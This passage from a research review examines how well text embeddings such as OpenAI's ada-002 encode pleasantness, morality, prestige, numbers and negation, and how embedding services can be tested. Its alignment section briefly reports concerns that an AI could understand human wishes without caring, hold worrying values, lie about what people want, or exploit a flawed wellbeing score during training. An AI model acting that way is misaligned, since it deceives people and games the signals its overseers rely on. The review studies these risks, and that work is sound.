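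DeBERTa's accuracy rises from near chance with one component to 74% with 300, slightly above that of Sentence Transformers, which did better with one component. This looks like another case of the accurate but low-variance property from the last section. An experimenter who looked only at the first component would have concluded that DeBERTa's embeddings contained almost no information about wellbeing.

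Pairing helped Cohere by 5.4 points and the other models by 0.3 to 1.8 points. The advantage disappeared with 300 components. This makes sense because pairing helps PCA find a direction, and a regression with 300 weights can find one from the labels. The gain was uneven, so Freire and colleagues were right to put little confidence in it.

### Did bigger models do better?

With 300 components, accuracy never fell as models within a family got larger, but with one component it sometimes did, most clearly for DeBERTa. Freire and colleagues suspect the 300-component trend is more representative, because those results varied less between templates.

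It may be better to treat the two trends as measuring different things. The 300-component results measure how much information about pleasantness a regression can extract using labels, and the one-component results measure how prominent pleasantness is. A larger model could easily encode pleasantness more accurately while also encoding many other things, some of which vary more than pleasantness does.

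In the 2023 post, Freire and colleagues found that DeBERTa's accuracy with ten components rose and then fell as the models grew, and suggested overfitting in the largest one. That seems unlikely, because a regression with ten weights and 13,738 training pairs can overfit very little, and PCA doesn't use the labels.

The upward trend has a weakness too. Larger models tend to return longer vectors, so 300 components make up 78% of the dimensions in a 384-number embedding but only 7% in a 4,096-number one. The size comparison also leaves out ada-002, which produced the headline result. Freire and colleagues say that the trend depends on the template and the model family, and they leave its exact form to future work.

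### What changed between the post and the paper

The two versions of the study use the same model and dataset, and their main results are within 0.2 points of each other, but they describe different methods for getting those results.

| | September 2023 post | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | Seven, two of which hold both scenarios | Five, each with one scenario |
| Headline for ada-002, one component | 73.7% in paired mode | 73.9% in single mode |
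| Best single-mode result, one component | 68.4% | At least 73.9% |
| Verdict on pairing | Confirmed as easier | Slightly better, with low confidence |
| More components | No gain from 100 or more | Best result uses 300 |

The post and the paper differ partly in how they present the results. The post compared the best paired result with the best single one, while the paper compared averages, which are less sensitive to one lucky setting. Their statements about components are compatible if accuracy improves only slightly after the first 50.

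The single-mode figures are harder to reconcile. The post already included the bare-text template, and the formula for single mode is the same in both versions, yet the best result rose by at least 5.5 points. Both versions used the same test set, so chance in the choice of test pairs can't explain the rise. Freire and colleagues don't explain it. It could come from the code, how they prepared the data, or the vectors that OpenAI returned.

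PCA could also magnify a small change. If two directions have almost equal variance and only one of them carries pleasantness, PCA may return almost any mixture of the two, depending on minor details. If the noise is equally large in both, a readout tilted by an angle θ from the useful direction has an accuracy of Φ(0.64 cos θ) instead of Φ(0.64). A tilt of about 41° would lower accuracy from 73.9% to 68.4%. This is speculation, and checking it would require the variance along each component, which neither version reports.

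Whatever the cause, the discrepancy matters more than the sampling error. A one-component accuracy from a single set-up could plausibly be off by five points, and the post's main conclusion about pairing did not hold when the set-up changed. Anyone repeating the test should publish the best score, the results for every template, and the variances of the leading components.

### The argument over what it means for alignment

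Freire and colleagues also put the post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, on 14 September 2023. In a short discussion on LessWrong, one reader found the result encouraging, arguing that human values may be complex and fragile but that language models are good at learning such things. Others thought the result had little to do with alignment.

One critic objected that the ETHICS dataset sorts arbitrary questions by simplistic moral theories, and that the pleasantness of everyday events is a very poor model of what people value. The critic therefore considered finding a direction for pleasantness about as relevant to alignment as finding one for how much something resembles a chair. They also asked whether anyone had expected an AI to be unable to model such simple preferences.

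Much of this objection is fair. People value honesty, achievement and the welfare of others, sometimes more than their own pleasure, and the test covers none of these. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset offers a narrow, crowdsourced view of ethics, that it reduces wellbeing to a single scale, and that its workers were mostly from the US. But the objection applies to the word "wellbeing" and the talk of human values, not to the measurement, because a direction that tracks pleasantness is still a fact about what the model represents.

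The chair comparison does point to a missing experiment, which is to run the same test on other concepts. If the first component of a suitable dataset captures chairs, colours and economics just as easily, the pleasantness result reflects something embeddings do for most concepts. Freire and colleagues tested only one concept, so they can't tell whether pleasantness is unusual in this respect.

Another objection was that knowing what people want is the easy part of alignment. A superintelligent AI would understand human wishes at least as well as people do, but might not care about them.

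Emmons replied that people could debate philosophically whether there had been any reason to doubt that models would learn such preferences, but that he and his colleagues had taken an empirical approach. Their largest models had generally done best, though without a clear scaling law. He called understanding of ETHICS "a blessing of scale", and said that GPT-4 had made this so much more obvious that the team stopped work on the project in the spring. He listed three remaining questions: how robust a model's knowledge of wellbeing is, whether it is robust enough to use as an optimisation target, and how it scales compared with knowledge of other concepts.

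This answers the critic who asked why anyone would run the test, but it doesn't show that models care about wellbeing, and Emmons did not claim that it did. The question of caring hardly applies to ada-002, which returns vectors and takes no actions. To learn what a model prefers, researchers need to study its choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) takes up that separate problem and reports that language models have coherent value systems, which grow stronger with scale and include some worrying values. A model could have such values even if it knew exactly what people would enjoy.

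Emmons's question about optimisation gives the better reason for the research. If a readout of wellbeing were reliable enough, developers could use it to reward another AI system during training. The embedding model would not need to care about anything, and it would have less opportunity to mislead than a chatbot, which could lie about what people want or decline to answer.

But 73.9% on ordinary pairs is very weak evidence of that kind of reliability. Training against a score pushes a system towards whatever the score overrates, including situations that no crowdworker thought to write down. RoBERTa-large ranked 79.5% of the test pairs correctly, yet Hendrycks and colleagues found that it gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,101 at 11.5. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth above the narrator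 having a severe car accident.

Rewording causes similar problems when researchers ask a model directly. Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues recall in *LLM ethics update* that GPT-3 labelled straightforward ethical scenarios correctly but made mistakes when they reworded harmless ones to seem bad and bad ones to seem harmless. No one has published comparable tests of the ada-002 direction. Emmons asked the right question, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about the answer.

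### No replication so far

No one appears to have published a rerun of the ETHICS test on embedding models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest study is probably *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026), which used embeddings alongside written answers and activations. It tested whether models distinguish between different kinds of goodness, and found that moral goodness distorted many models' judgments of grammar and price.

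Most of the related work uses activations, and it broadly supports the idea that pleasantness has a simple direction. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which appeared a month after the post, applied PCA to activations for high- and low-utility scenarios and found that the first component accounted for far more variance than the next nine. The ada-002 study lacked this measurement, although high variance doesn't guarantee accurate rankings, as the earlier derivation showed. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also used the ETHICS dataset. It extracted utility directions from two Llama 2 models using 20, 50 and 100 pairs, and compared the directions that different methods produced.

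*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) takes an approach closer to the original. It uses nine emotion names and about 450 unlabelled sentences to find a direction for valence, meaning how positive or negative an emotion is, by choosing the direction along which the nine emotions spread out most. On activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that direction separated positive from negative sentences with an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a classifier trained on 6,920 labels. As with ada-002, most of the performance came without labels, and a dataset full of emotional contrasts made valence the easiest thing to find. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports valence correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 in two other open models, one of which encodes valence in its early layers while the other builds it up gradually through the late ones.

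The ETHICS examples that Hendrycks and colleagues print are all in the first person, so a direction that fits them might track only the narrator's pleasure and pain. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports this pattern in the activations of 25 language models. Sentences about pain scored 0.84 standard deviations above the reference average in the first person, but 0.07 below it in the third. Rewriting a few hundred pairs to be about someone else, such as changing the toothbrush pair to be about a neighbour's gums, would be an easy way to test whether embeddings have the same limitation.

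## What other properties have been tested from embeddings?

Freire and colleagues tested only pleasantness, but other researchers have looked for moral approval, prestige, the size of numbers and negation in output embeddings. A simple readout usually finds broad judgments about a whole text, but exact details are harder to find, and the result can depend heavily on which readout researchers choose.

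### A moral direction

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) used PCA to look for a direction corresponding to right and wrong in the embeddings of Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT with extra training to give similar sentences similar vectors. They started with 64 verbs, from positive ones such as "compliment" and "welcome" through everyday ones such as "eat" and "travel" to "murder" and "torture". They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the ten embeddings to reduce the influence of any one wording. The moral score of a verb or phrase was its position along the first principal component.

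That component accounted for 25.64% of the variance, which the paper wrongly calls the majority. This was more than twice the 12.11% for the Universal Sentence Encoder, an older model in which the researchers found no single moral direction.

They compared the scores with answers from two groups, 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and 234 workers on Mechanical Turk. Both groups answered 117 yes-or-no questions about actions, most of them with some context, such as "kill time" instead of "kill". The scores correlated with the share of "yes" answers at 0.78 in the first group and 0.79 in the second. The second and third components had correlations of 0.03 and −0.01, so almost all the moral information that PCA found was in the first component.

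A correlation of 0.78 still leaves about 39% of the variation in human answers unexplained. Some examples, on a scale from −1 to 1, show where the scores and the people differ:

| Action | Moral direction | Darmstadt | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
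| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The direction separates "killing people" from "killing time", although the PCA input included "kill" only as a bare verb. It does badly on "eating meat", but the two groups of people disagreed with each other about that, so no score could have matched both.

The correlation depended heavily on the choice of verbs. It was weaker with randomly chosen common verbs, and in one case it disappeared. When the researchers used a second set of clearly good and bad verbs that shared none with the first, the resulting direction correlated with the original at 0.92.

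Probably the most impressive result is from Schramowski and colleagues, who tested the moral direction on 966 pairs of statements from the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, which also supplied the pleasantness pairs. One pair contrasts shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person. The moral direction identified the better action in 84.16% of pairs. This isn't comparable with the 73.9% for pleasantness because the pairs are so different. But the moral direction worked on whole statements even though it came from questions about single verbs, whereas Freire and colleagues fitted and tested their readout on the same kind of scenario.

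Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to filter GPT-2's output. As GPT-2 wrote, their program scored the text with each likely next word added and removed the words that took the score below a threshold. With the filter, 1.17% of prompts led to at least one highly toxic continuation, compared with 9.82% for ordinary GPT-2. Part of the improvement came from other changes to how GPT-2 picked its words. On toxic prompts, those changes alone lowered the average worst-case toxicity from 0.74 to 0.66, and adding the filter lowered it to 0.39. This shows that an outside program can use the direction, but it doesn't show that Sentence-BERT uses it.

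The researchers could not run the test on GPT-3 because its API returned only text at the time. Instead, they gave GPT-3 the questions with two worked examples, and its answers matched the human majority's 86.48% of the time. They predicted that its embeddings would also contain a moral direction. By the time of the wellbeing test, anyone could have checked this prediction, because OpenAI was selling embeddings from GPT-3 models.

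### Older tests for social bias

The method grew out of research on stereotypes in word vectors. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, modelled on a psychological test of how quickly people associate two ideas. For a word *w* and two sets of words *A* and *B*, the association is

s(*w*) = average cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*.

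If *A* contains men's names and *B* women's names, a positive score for "engineer" means its vector is closer to the men's names. A year earlier, Bolukbasi and colleagues had found a gender direction by running PCA on the differences between paired words. The paired mode of the wellbeing test uses the same calculation, with scenarios instead of words.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, embedded whole sentences. They compared a question such as "Should I kill?" with two opposite answers, and scored the verb by subtracting the question's cosine with "no" from its cosine with "yes". These scores correlated with the verbs' word-association scores at 0.73 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.88 for Sentence-BERT. The word vectors came from a different model, so the agreement suggests that the moral associations come from ordinary language and not from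 a quirk of one model. The correlations are probably inflated, because the verbs were those that the word test had ranked as most positive or most negative, and leaving out the middle of a range tends to raise a correlation.

More recent research on bias often goes beyond testing. For example, *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) compares ways of changing gender and political bias in a model that retrieves documents for a chatbot. One of these ways is to retrain the embedding model.

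### Prestige in thirteen languages

Libovický (2023), in *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, applied the moral-direction method to four multilingual models. He used 40 European countries and 60 jobs, and chose the jobs so that half were high and half low in prestige according to a US survey. One set of sentences stated that people come from a country, another that being from the country is prestigious, and a third that working in a job is prestigious. He used machine translation to produce the sentences in 12 languages besides English.

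The neutral sentences about countries did not mention wealth or politics. Even so, the first component separated Western from Eastern Europe in all 13 languages for three of the models, and in 11 for the fourth. Its average correlation with GDP ranged from 0.47 to 0.79 across models.

Adding the word "prestigious" to the sentences barely changed these results. Perhaps the models associate prestige with rich Western countries, or the East–West difference may be so large that PCA finds it first whatever the sentences are about. PCA can't distinguish these explanations, so having "prestigious" in the template doesn't show that the country component is a prestige direction.

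The first component separated high-prestige jobs from low-prestige jobs with 85% to 93% accuracy. This was a fairly easy test, because the list contained only jobs at the two extremes of prestige.

Libovický then used the job direction to score countries. In three models, the resulting order was mostly meaningless. In the fourth, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, the scores correlated with GDP at 0.41 and followed the East–West divide in 9 of the 13 languages. That model seems to represent job prestige and national wealth along partly the same direction, so software that uses it could discriminate by nationality. Applying a direction from one set of texts to another is a good way to test whether two properties overlap, and it requires only embeddings.

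### Can embeddings tell 20% from 5%?

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested how well embeddings preserve numbers. They built 1,000 triples, each with a question and two answers that differ only in a number. For example, one question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and the answers say that an investor called Alice owns 20% or 5%. They counted a model as right if the question's embedding had a higher cosine similarity to the correct answer's embedding than to the wrong answer's.

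Accuracy averaged 54% across 13 models and all number formats, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and older, BERT-like ones averaged 51%. Extra training on financial text made no clear difference, although all the questions were about finance.

The researchers repeated the test with numbers in 18 formats, and the format mattered more than the type of model. Average accuracy was 62% for decimals such as 0.8 but 50% for four-digit integers. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which is available only through an API, scored 67.6% on the decimals and 50.6% on the integers. Models often split long numbers into several tokens, which may obscure the numbers' size. That can't be the whole explanation, because writing the numbers in words helped only slightly.

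Context also made the task harder. Deng and colleagues embedded 1,000 versions of a long sentence about a shareholding, changing only the number, from 1 to 1,000. The embeddings for neighbouring numbers were almost identical, and much more similar than when the numbers were embedded alone. Most models also did better when the questions were reduced to the form "Which number is above 200?"

It would be easy to conclude that the embeddings contain little information about numbers, but cosine ranking can't establish that. If every embedding has length one, the ranking depends on

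cos(**q**, **a**⁺) − cos(**q**, **a**⁻) = **q** · (**a**⁺ − **a**⁻),

where **q** is the question and **a**⁺ and **a**⁻ are the right and wrong answers. The difference in brackets reflects only the change of number, since nothing else in the text differs. But the weights come from the question. In these triples, the larger number is always right for "above" and the smaller one for "below". The question's embedding therefore has to lean towards larger numbers in one case and smaller numbers in the other. If it doesn't, the ranking fails, however clearly the answers encode their numbers.

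Suppose the 20% answer has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), the 5% answer has (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the question has (1, 0, 0). Both answers have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the question, so they tie in the ranking. But a linear readout with weights (0, 1, −1) gives them scores of 0.6 and −0.6.

One result suggests something like this. The models were much more accurate on "above" questions than on "below" questions, as would happen if the questions' embeddings tended to be closer to those of larger numbers regardless of the wording. If they were always closer to the larger number, accuracy would average 50% over both kinds of question, even though the embeddings would have to distinguish the numbers.

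Deng and colleagues also trained a linear regression on 70% of the answers to predict the number in an answer from its embedding, and tested it on the rest. They reported that numbers were easier to predict from the BERT-like models' embeddings, even though the other models had ranked answers better. They concluded that probing may not reliably indicate performance on real tasks.

There is a problem with the measure behind that comparison. They reported adjusted R², which is

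adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *p* − 1),

where R² is the share of the variation that the regression predicts, *n* is the number of test answers and *p* is the number of coordinates. The adjustment should lower the score of a regression with many weights. But all 13 published values are above 1, which can happen only if the embeddings have at least as many coordinates as there are test answers. The last bracket is then negative, so a worse fit gives a *higher* adjusted score.

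The published values can be converted back if *n* is 300, which is 30% of 1,000. (It must be below 385, or the 384-number embeddings of MiniLM-L6 couldn't have scored above 1.) Rounding leaves an uncertainty of up to about 0.06 in the converted values:

| Model | Cosine ranking, original format | Reported adjusted R² | Implied R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 50.6% | 4.98 | −0.13 |
| finance-embedding | 53.4% | 1.99 | −0.55 |
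| MPNet | 51.5% | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 52.7% | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 53.7% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 52.1% | 1.01 | 0.87 |

A negative R² means a model's predictions are worse than always predicting the average. The two models with the highest reported scores therefore have the worst fits, and the BERT-like models do worse on average than the others. There is still good evidence for the more general point that probing and ranking can disagree. A regression on text-embedding-3-small predicts the numbers quite accurately, while cosine ranking on the same model is barely better than guessing.

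Some of that accuracy may come from the wording around the number, since price-to-earnings ratios and ownership stakes, for example, tend to have different ranges. The researchers also made the questions in pairs with the same context, so similar answers could appear in both the training and test data. A fairer test would put all the answers about one context in either the training data or the test data.

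### Negation and truth

Negation causes similar trouble for cosine ranking. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and negated the first sentence in each pair. For example, "The horse is white" became "The horse is not white." Cao then tested whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair.

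When people had rated two sentences as very different, the original was closer to its own negation than to the other sentence in 99.27% of cases, averaged over the models. That is a minor failure at most, since a sentence and its negation share a topic. It is more telling that the negation was also closer in almost a quarter of cases where people had rated the two sentences as nearly equivalent. For example, one model gave a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity a similarity of 0.82 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation.

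Cao suspected that the embeddings contained information about negation but that cosine similarity gave it too little weight. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so it is possible to measure how much each coordinate helps to put a paraphrase closer than a negation. If v̄ₖ is the average help from coordinate *k*, rescaled so that the largest is 1, its new weight is proportional to

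e^(*a* v̄ₖ),

where *a* controls how strongly the helpful coordinates count. This improved performance on both simple and complex negation tasks without any change to the models. It did need labelled examples of paraphrases and negations, so it is closer to a fitted readout than to ordinary cosine ranking.

Cao tested only open models, but the method would work on any embedding service. *Benchmarking Embedding Models for ESG Data* (2026), which compares models for environmental, social and governance data, already includes five API-only models from OpenAI and Google, including ada-002.

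*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) tests whether negation corresponds to a direction in the embeddings of image-and-text models like CLIP. Subtracting the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" gives broadly similar directions for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. The shared direction also ranked images without a concept above images with it, with an AUROC of 0.70, so it has some connection to meaning beyond the presence of the word "not". The paper locates the models' failure on negation "at the interface level", in how programs compare the embeddings, rather than in the embeddings themselves.

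Truth is more complicated because it depends on both the facts and whether the statement is negated. Most of the evidence comes from activations. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes earlier work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that readouts trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Representing truth required two dimensions, one of which tracked whether a statement was affirmative or negative. The same structure may not survive in an output embedding, but tests for truth there should include negated statements from the start. Without them, a readout that works only on affirmative statements could easily look successful.

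### How much detail fits in one vector?

The Generative Embedding Benchmark uses a much more powerful readout than cosine ranking. Li and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to answer questions from an image's embedding, using about 738,000 conversations about other images. A decoder like this can use information in almost any form, so a correct answer shows only that the information is recoverable. When the decoder fails, the information is more likely to be missing than when a cosine ranking fails.

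The main scores were only 28% to 33%. One model scored 32.92% with the right embedding, 21.13% with another image's embedding, and 20.25% with zeros in place of the embedding. The right embedding therefore added only about 12 points to what the decoder could guess from the question.

The scores varied greatly with the kind of detail. In one version of the test, the embedding model received only the image, and in another it received the question as well. The best scores from the seven models were:

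| Subject of the question | Image alone in the embedding | Image and question in the embedding | Reference model with the image itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and scenes | 62.67% | 81.67% | 81.67% |
| Text in photographs | 23.67% | 59.37% | 85.60% |
| Charts and documents | 15.19% | 55.64% | 85.63% |

An embedding of the image alone seems to keep the general scene but lose most of the exact words and numbers, which fits the results on numbers in text. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because many of the questions about objects and scenes have yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, which are much easier for a decoder to guess than the total on a receipt.

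Even this readout gives only a minimum for how much information survives in the embedding, and a better decoder might recover more. In a preliminary study, Li and colleagues scored 57.01% when they trained the whole decoder and 37.96% when they used a method that adjusts far fewer weights. When they trained the whole decoder on only 25,000 conversations, the score was 30.68%. The embeddings were the same each time.

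Search performance was a poor guide to how much detail the embeddings kept. Among five models with scores on a standard search benchmark, the one that ranked second on the benchmark ranked last at keeping detail when the embedding included the question.

Including the question raised the best overall score from 33.21% to 65.56%, although the training also differed between the two versions. Naming pleasantness in a prompt is the same kind of help, but it made almost no difference in the wellbeing test. Pleasantness may already have been prominent in those embeddings, while an embedding keeps a detail like a jersey number in a photograph of a basketball game only if something marks it as important. The number can also displace other details. The decoder answered "14" to a question about a jersey's colour when Li and colleagues gave the embedding model a question about a jersey number.

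## Which models can be tested, including those behind an API?

An embedding-only test works on any model that returns a vector for whatever text the tester sends, returns nearly the same vector when the same text is sent again, and doesn't change during the experiment. Embedding services meet the first requirement. A search product that computes embeddings internally but shows only ranked documents can't be tested this way.

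The tester can check repeatability by sending a few hundred scenarios twice. Tiny differences matter little, since they can only reverse the order of pairs whose scores were almost equal.

The version is harder to confirm, because a model's name doesn't always identify it. In 2024, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* listed versions 1 and 2 of text-embedding-ada-002 under the same name. Freire and colleagues give only the name. A version change could in principle explain the jump in their single-mode accuracy between the blog post and the paper, but there is no evidence that OpenAI's own service switched versions in that time.

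When a provider replaces a model, the tester has to embed every text again and refit the readout. This step is easy to miss because ada-002 and the newer text-embedding-3-small both return 1,536 numbers. A program would apply the old weights to the new vectors without raising an error, but the scores would be meaningless because the coordinates of separately trained models don't correspond. Publishing the vectors along with the results takes little effort and lets other researchers repeat the analysis even after the provider has withdrawn the model.

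### Four classes of model

| Class | Examples | What the tester works with |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding models with open weights | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, NV-Embed-v2, all-mpnet-base-v2 | The output vector of a downloaded model |
| Embedding models available only through an API | text-embedding-ada-002, gemini-embedding-2 | The output vector that the provider sends |
| Ordinary language models with open weights | DeBERTa, Llama 3 | Activations, which the tester has to pool |
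| Chat models available only through an API | GPT-4o mini | Text, and sometimes the probabilities of words |

A tester who can choose should probably start with an open embedding model. A downloaded copy can't change or disappear, and the tester can look at its activations later if the embeddings show something interesting. The test is still embedding-only as long as it uses only the final vectors. Open models can also be as good as commercial ones. When Deng and colleagues tested embeddings of numbers, NV-Embed-v2 scored 74.2% on decimals such as 0.8 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 69.2%, both above OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

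The method is needed mainly for embedding models behind an API, because the tester can see only their output embeddings.

An ordinary language model has no official vector for a whole text. Whoever runs it must choose a layer and a pooling method, and either choice can change the result. Testing a vector obtained this way is activation probing, even if the tester ends up with one vector per text. In the wellbeing study, Freire and colleagues ran the DeBERTa models and picked out the first token's vector themselves, so that part of the study was not an embedding-only test.

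### What OpenAI and Google offer

Cohere, Voyage AI and Mistral have also sold embeddings, but the OpenAI and Google examples show which settings a tester needs to look up for any provider.

| Model | Default length | Shortened vectors | Task instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 1,536 | Not offered | None |
| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | Rescaled to length one | None |
| text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | Rescaled to length one | None |
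| gemini-embedding-001 | 3,072 | Not rescaled | A separate setting |
| gemini-embedding-2 | 3,072 | Rescaled to length one | Part of the text |

At their default number of dimensions, all five models return unit-length vectors. The first four accept only text, while gemini-embedding-2 embeds text, images, video, audio and PDF documents in one space. With gemini-embedding-2, a tester could fit a pleasantness direction on written scenarios and try it on photographs.

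Cost can't explain why there has been no rerun. OpenAI lists *text-embedding-ada-002* at $0.10 per million tokens. The training and ordinary test sets of ETHICS Utilitarianism together contain 37,092 scenarios. If a scenario averages 30 tokens, embedding them all with the bare-text template would cost about 11 cents.

A bigger risk is that the provider will retire the model. In late 2026, OpenAI listed no upcoming shutdowns of embedding models, and it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Google Cloud's *Model versions* gives no retirement date for gemini-embedding-001, but the older text-embedding-004 and text-embedding-005 are due to be retired on 1 April 2027. The date can depend on which service the tester uses. According to AI Tools History Archive's *Google text-embedding-004*, Google shut that model down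 on its Gemini API on 14 January 2026, more than a year before the Google Cloud date.

### How the settings change a test

Shortening a vector means keeping only its first coordinates. Google's *Embeddings* explains that Google trains its models with Matryoshka Representation Learning, which makes the beginning of each vector usable as a simpler embedding. The loss in ordinary use is small. On MTEB, a benchmark that combines many tasks such as search and classification, gemini-embedding-001 scores 68.16 with 2,048 coordinates and 63.31 with 128. But a benchmark average can't show whether a particular property survives, and one that mostly affects the later coordinates could disappear.

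Standardising makes the number of coordinates matter more, because it gives each one an equal share of the total variance. A tester who keeps 768 of 3,072 numbers discards three quarters of the variance that PCA would have analysed, and the first component may be quite different. It makes sense to run the main test at full length, then repeat it with shorter vectors. If the first component still ranks scenarios well at 128 numbers, pleasantness must be prominent even in the model's most compressed description of a text.

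Normalisation, or rescaling to length one, can change which scenario gets the higher score. Shortened vectors from gemini-embedding-001 have different lengths, and the user has to rescale them. Suppose that after rescaling, the soft toothbrush would score 0.50 and the painful one 0.40. If their shortened vectors have lengths of 0.6 and 0.9, their scores before rescaling are 0.30 and 0.36, so the painful one scores higher. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it divides by length, but a linear readout doesn't. But if a model encoded the intensity of an experience in the length of its vector, a provider that rescales every vector would hide that from the tester.

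Task instructions adjust a text's embedding to its intended use. For gemini-embedding-001, Google offers eight task types, including classification, clustering and semantic similarity. Google gives sentiment analysis, which is close to judging pleasantness, as an example use of classification. Choosing classification is therefore a little like naming pleasantness in the prompt, so semantic similarity is more neutral. With gemini-embedding-2, the user writes the task before the text, as in "task: classification | query:", which makes it part of the prompt template. Google strongly recommends this, but a tester can compare the results with those for the bare text.

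The tester should use the same instruction for every text, whatever the task. This is easy to get wrong in semantic projection because the phrase "a pleasant experience" looks like a search query and the scenarios look like documents. Google has separate formats for queries and documents, and mixing them adds a difference unrelated to pleasantness.

Given a plain list of texts, Google's gemini-embedding-001 returns one vector for each, while gemini-embedding-2 combines them into a single vector. A tester who switches to the newer model without changing the program could get one embedding for a whole batch of scenarios. The newer model returns separate vectors if the user wraps each text as its own item.

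### Which models from the wellbeing study are still available?

Only one of the four OpenAI models in the study, ada-002, is still available. OpenAI announced the end of text-similarity-ada-001, -babbage-001 and -curie-001 on 6 July 2023 and shut them down on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. The announcement came two months before the blog post, and the shutdown came before Freire and colleagues posted their paper in February 2024. Few customers would have noticed, because ada-002 already accounted for 99.9% of embedding use on OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*.

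The loss is serious for the wellbeing study, though, because those three models made up its entire size comparison within OpenAI's family, and nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat it. A new comparison could use text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, but two models are too few to show much of a trend.

The four DeBERTa models and three Sentence Transformers have open weights, so anyone with a copy can run them. The three Cohere models are harder to identify because the paper calls them only "small", "medium" and "large", with no version or date. Even if Cohere still accepted those names, a researcher couldn't tell from the paper whether they referred to the same models.

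### What a result for ada-002 describes

Developers usually make an embedding model by taking a language model and training it further on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. This is contrastive training. (The name is unfortunately similar to "contrast pair", but the pairs have a different purpose.) In a common version, the model embeds a batch of pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂) and so on, and training reduces

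loss for pair *i* = −log [ e^(cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)/τ) ].

Here cos(*x*, *y*) is the cosine between the embeddings of two texts, the sum runs over every *y* in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the closest texts count. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for *x*ᵢ from the batch. If τ is 0.1 and *x*ᵢ has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner but 0.6 and 0.3 with two other texts, that probability is about 88%. Training raises this probability by moving partners closer together and other pairs further apart.

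It isn't obvious how this affects pleasantness. If the pairs include product reviews and their titles, a cheerful title usually belongs to a cheerful review, so representing mood helps the model find the right partner. But most of the wrong partners in a random batch are about a different subject, so the model can reject them by topic alone. Training might then move the two toothbrush scenarios closer together, since both are about toothbrushes. Deng and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that embedding models are bad with numbers for a similar reason, because their training emphasizes the meaning of whole sentences over details.

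Freire and colleagues conclude that ada-002 competes with fine-tuned BERT models "solely based on its pretraining". This is true in the sense that they did not train it on ETHICS. The claim is much less secure if "pretraining" means learning to predict text, as most readers would assume. Their reference list includes a 2022 OpenAI paper, *Text and code embeddings by contrastive pre-training*. That paper came out before ada-002, but OpenAI describes ada-002 as an improved version of its ada embedding model, so it probably had contrastive training too. The paper's title calls this training "pre-training", so the conclusion is defensible as terminology, but it doesn't establish which stage of training made pleasantness so prominent.

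The study's Sentence Transformers were also trained on similarity, but their first component did little better than that of DeBERTa, which had no such training. Contrastive training is therefore not enough by itself to make pleasantness the leading direction. DeBERTa did much better with 300 components, which shows that a model can learn a lot about pleasantness without training on similarity. This is better evidence for the value of pretraining than the headline result, but it supports only the weaker claim that a readout trained on labels can find the information.

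A direct test would compare an open language model with an embedding model built from it, using the same scenarios and pooling. If the first component ranked pairs equally well in both, that ability would come from pretraining, but if it ranked them well only in the embedding model, the ability would come from contrastive training. The test requires activations from the original model, so nobody outside OpenAI can run it on ada-002.

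For the same reason, the result for ada-002 doesn't carry over to GPT-3 or to the models behind ChatGPT. An embedding model and a chat model from the same company may be built from the same earlier model, but developers then train one to give similar texts similar embeddings and the other to hold conversations. Either kind of training could change how the model represents pleasantness. Gemini and gemini-embedding-2 therefore need separate tests, even though they share a brand name.

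Ada-002 is also older than OpenAI's current chat models. OpenAI released it in December 2022, before GPT-4, and was still selling it when it scheduled GPT-4 for shutdown in October 2026. Even if ada-002 was a good guide to OpenAI's chat models when it was new, there is little reason to think it still is.

The result can still be useful, because companies use embedding models to search documents, recommend products and sort messages, and what such a model represents can affect all of these. But finding out what a chat model represents requires testing the chat model itself.

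### A substitute for chat models

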